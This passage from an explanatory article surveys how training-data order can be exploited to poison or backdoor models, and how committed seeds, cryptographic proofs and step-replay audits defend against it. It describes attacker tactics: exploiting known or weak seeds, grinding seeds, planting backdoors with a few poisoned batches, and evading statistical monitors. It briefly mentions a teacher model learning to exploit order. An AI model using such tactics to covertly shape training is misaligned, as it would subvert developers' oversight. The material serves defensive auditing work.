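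Anyone who knows the seed and the code can repeat this calculation before training starts. They can also exploit it, because the shuffle depends on the examples' positions in the file, not their contents. With a seed of 5, the third example in the file always comes last in the first epoch, so a supplier who knows the seed and arranges the file can put poison in third place and the developer's shuffle will move it to the end.

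To prevent this, the developer needs a secret seed from a range too large to search. Even that may not be enough if the attacker can see some of the generator's output. Prabhu and colleagues note that attackers can work out the internal state of the Mersenne Twister, a widely used generator, from the numbers it produces. A cryptographically secure generator prevents this, because no practical calculation can distinguish its output from true randomness.

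### Weak seeds in common software

Prabhu and colleagues surveyed how machine-learning software chooses its seeds when the user doesn't set one.

| Software | Default source of the seed |
|---|---|
| PyTorch | The operating system's randomness, but the clock on 32-bit Windows |
| TensorFlow, NumPy | The operating system's randomness |
| JAX | None: the user must supply a seed |
| Keras | The fixed text "global_seed" |
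| TensorFlow's version of Keras | A random number from 1 to a billion |
| TensorFlow Federated, for privacy noise | The clock |

An attacker can read a fixed seed in the source code, and a computer can quickly try a billion seeds. Seeds taken from a clock are not much safer. In an example from Prabhu and colleagues, an attacker who knows a server's start time to within ten seconds has only about ten million seeds to try if the clock is precise to one microsecond. The attacker still needs a way to recognise the right seed, such as a leaked batch or some other output from the same generator. JAX's rule makes experiments easy to repeat but leaves security to the user, and attackers can also use a seed published for reproducibility.

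An attacker who can replace the random number generator doesn't need to guess. Dahiya and colleagues showed this with randomised smoothing, a method that adds random noise to an input many times to certify how much the input can be altered before a classifier's answer changes. They modified one bit in every 64 produced by NumPy's default generator. The resulting certificates overstated or understated robustness by up to 81 times, yet the modified generator passed the randomness tests that NIST recommends. They attacked the noise, not the order of training data, but a shuffle that uses a compromised generator is no better protected.

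### Replacing unsafe calls

Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard to secure random numbers without changing the machine-learning library itself. The tool searches the library's source code for every function that depends on the basic random-number functions. When the user's program starts, RNGGuard replaces those basic functions in memory with safer versions. For example, if a call doesn't specify a generator, RNGGuard supplies one with a seed from the operating system. An optional second mode also runs statistical tests on the numbers during training.

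One epoch of training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds with the replacements (47% longer) and 132 seconds with the tests. Protecting only the shuffle should add far less time, since a program normally shuffles once per epoch and the replacement added 0.007 milliseconds to a shuffle of 1,000 items. For differentially private training, the tests raised the time from 55 to 571 seconds. Running them alongside training reduced the time to 374 seconds, and testing only every tenth sequence reduced it to 108.

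The statistical tests are a weak defence against hostile orders. They raise a warning when a result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so 10,000 tests on truly random numbers would produce about 100 false alarms. They also check only the numbers, not the examples. Every complete order of a dataset contains each position exactly once, so a hostile order has the same overall spread of numbers as a random one.

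Prabhu and colleagues demonstrated RNGGuard on an attack that changed a network's starting parameters, but did not test it against reordered data. RNGGuard would not stop the attacker in Shumailov and colleagues' experiments from rearranging the batches after the program had shuffled them.

### Fixing the data before drawing the order

*The Order Is The Message* proposes independent shuffling as a defence against a teacher model that learns to exploit order. The teacher may write or select the examples, but a process outside its control shuffles them. The same rule works for human suppliers. The data must be final before anyone draws the seed, since a supplier who learns the seed first can arrange the file so that the shuffle produces the order they want. Shuffling also means the developer gives up any benefit from a carefully chosen order.

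An outsider can check this procedure if the trainer commits to the data in advance. A cryptographic hash turns a file into a short string of characters, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. A trainer who publishes the hash can keep the data private but can't later substitute different data.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, calculate the seed from the hashes of all the examples:

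$$s=H(h_1,\,h_2,\,\dots,\,h_N,\,r).$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $h_i$ is the hash of example $i$, and $r$ is an extra number the trainer supplies. The seed determines both the order and the network's starting parameters. Changing one bit of one example produces an unrelated order, so a trainer can't easily find a false dataset that fits a model they have already trained. An auditor needs only the hashes and $r$ to recalculate the order.

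The trainer chooses $r$, a 32-bit number, so that he can run the same experiment with different seeds, but this choice also lets a dishonest trainer try about 4.3 billion orders and keep the one he likes best. In the earlier example with five poisoned values among 100, about one order in 75 million puts all five at the end, so he could expect to find about 57 suitable seeds. Removing $r$ would not solve the problem, because he could change an unimportant character in the data and get a new order. With a large dataset he could not find a perfect arrangement this way, but he could still choose the best of the billions of orders he tried.

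It is better to draw the training order from random bits that don't exist yet when the trainer commits to the data. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), the trainer publishes a commitment to each example, with the commitments sorted by value, and then draws the training order from a public source of timestamped random bits. The sorting means the trainer gains nothing by arranging the file, and the timestamp shows that he couldn't have known the bits before committing to the data.

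He must also have only one attempt, or he could abandon every run with an order that doesn't help him and start again. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) deals with this in its own protocol by having the verifier register each attempt and treat an abandoned run as a failure.

A trainer can use the same approach for data that arrive in stages. Choi and colleagues suggest calculating a new seed for each dataset before training on it, which would suit a chatbot that learns every night from that day's ratings. Each dataset has to be large enough that the trainer can't try every order. Their method does not cover reinforcement learning or fully online learning, where the examples don't exist in advance.

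### Checking that training followed the order

A published seed establishes what the order should have been, but the trainer may have used a different one. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that trainers save the model at intervals and keep a log, so that a verifier can repeat some of the steps and compare the results. Graphics processors introduce small numerical differences, so the results rarely match exactly and the verifier must allow some error. Attackers can exploit that tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes attacks that can always produce a false log that the original check accepts.

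Choi and colleagues look for signs of the training order in the saved models. A language model temporarily does better on text it has just seen, so the loss on a passage should fall most between the models saved just before and just after training on it. To test the claimed order, the auditor samples passages said to come from one segment of training and counts those whose loss fell over that segment by more than the median for the whole training set. If the claimed segment is wrong, about half should exceed the median, and the probability that at least 65 of 100 would is about 0.2%.

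This test and their other statistical checks use about 1.3% of the original training compute if the auditor samples 1% of the data. But the test shows only which segment an example belonged to. In the main experiment, a small GPT-2 model was trained for 18,000 steps and saved every 1,000, so a trainer could have rearranged the data within each thousand steps unnoticed. To check the order inside a segment, the auditor has to repeat the training. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods miss small additions of data and so can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

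*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a check for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. Before training starts, the customer publishes a hash of the data, along with the training order, seeds and other settings. After training, the company commits to its saved models before a random draw decides which intervals a committee will repeat. The committee compares gradients at the end of each repeated interval and accepts differences up to a limit measured beforehand on several kinds of graphics processor.

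With intervals of 2,000 steps, this added 14.3% to the computation for a Qwen3 model. When the settings stayed the same, the check wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. When the limit was measured on one dataset and used for another, it wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of intervals. The check defeated every attack tested. One attack was designed to stay within the limit, but it could not change the model's targeted answers. The same attack got past three earlier methods, including proof of learning and Choi and colleagues' method, in at least one setting each.

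Su and colleagues tested skipped batches, outdated gradients and altered data, but not reordered examples. If a company used the right examples in the wrong order within an interval, the final model would differ only by the effect of the order. At a low learning rate, this effect might be small enough to pass as a hardware difference, but such differences could still add up over many intervals.

Liu and Sharma's program checks individual training steps. It keeps a signed record of every step, including a hash of the batch and compact fingerprints of the model and optimizer before and after the update. After recording each step, the program randomly chooses whether to repeat it, and it repeats about 1% of steps. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the program slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%.

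If a trainer secretly uses a different batch in $k$ steps, the chance that none of them is repeated is $0.99^k$. That is 8% for 250 steps but 96% for four, and Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with four fully poisoned batches. Liu and Sharma report that they would almost certainly detect attacks large enough to matter, but they spread those attacks evenly through training. They also assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate the program that signs the record, although it runs on the trainer's own computer.

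Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use cryptographic proofs to show that every SGD step followed the committed order, without revealing the data or the model's parameters. Such proofs don't depend on sampling or on trust in the trainer's computer. The cost was as low as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

Proving training takes much longer for large language models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a thousand steps would take roughly one and a half to three days. Secure hardware is faster but requires trust in its manufacturer.

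None of these checks shows that an order is harmless. If the trainer declares a harmful order and then follows it, the record will be accurate and the proof will be valid. The auditor also has to confirm that the order came from a seed the trainer could not choose.

### Looking for a hostile order

Without a committed order, a developer would have to recognise a hostile order by its effects. Inspecting the examples can't reveal a hostile order, because every example may be genuine and the dataset's contents unchanged. LeDoux's measure of how much of the gradient depends on order doesn't help either, since it gave nearly the same result for orders that worked and orders that failed.

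LeDoux suggests several other signals, including the correlation between successive batch gradients. One way to measure this is by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\frac{g_t^{\top}g_{t+1}}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_{t+1}\|}.$$

Several high values in a row mean that successive batches keep pushing the model in similar directions, which could be the result of a deliberate order. But this could also happen early in training, when most batches teach the same basic patterns, or when the developer uses a curriculum or groups similar documents. LeDoux found that the measure differed between training orders in modular addition, but says that nobody has established how often such measures would raise false alarms. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step would produce about 143 alarms in a run of 143,000 steps. An attacker who knew the measure could also look for a harmful order that keeps its values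 normal.

Crude attacks are easier to detect. A random shuffle almost never produces single-class batches, and sorting examples by loss makes the average loss vary much more between batches than usual. A developer can monitor the classes and average loss in each batch with very little extra compute, but neither check would detect an attacker who reorders whole batches. Comparing each batch's hash with a committed order is more reliable, because it detects any change and never raises a false alarm when nobody has tampered with the data or its order.

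### What a secure shuffle cannot remove

If the developer draws a secret seed after the data are final, outsiders can't time their poison within a training stage, and suppliers can't choose where their examples go. If the developer also checks every batch as it reaches the model, hostile loading software can't reorder, regroup, omit or repeat examples unnoticed. The attacks on asynchronous training would still be possible, because they work by delaying updates. Repeating the affected steps could reveal these attacks, since Su and colleagues detected outdated gradients among other deviations.

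Poison that is already in the data passes all these checks, because the trainer commits to the poisoned examples along with the clean ones. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list this as a major limitation of their protocol. A secure shuffle may help the attacker by spreading a few hundred poisoned documents over many training steps, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Shuffling within each stage also doesn't protect against poison spread across stages. An attacker who poisons both the fine-tuning data and the preference data doesn't need to know either seed, because he can expect the preference data to come second. A hostile user who adjusts his ratings after each nightly update keeps his advantage, because each new seed affects only the order within that night's data.

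A reliable training record can still help after someone discovers the poison. Liu and Sharma's record lets a verifier check whether a training run used a particular piece of text. If every stage had such a record, a developer who found a poisoned document could identify which models trained on it and at which steps.
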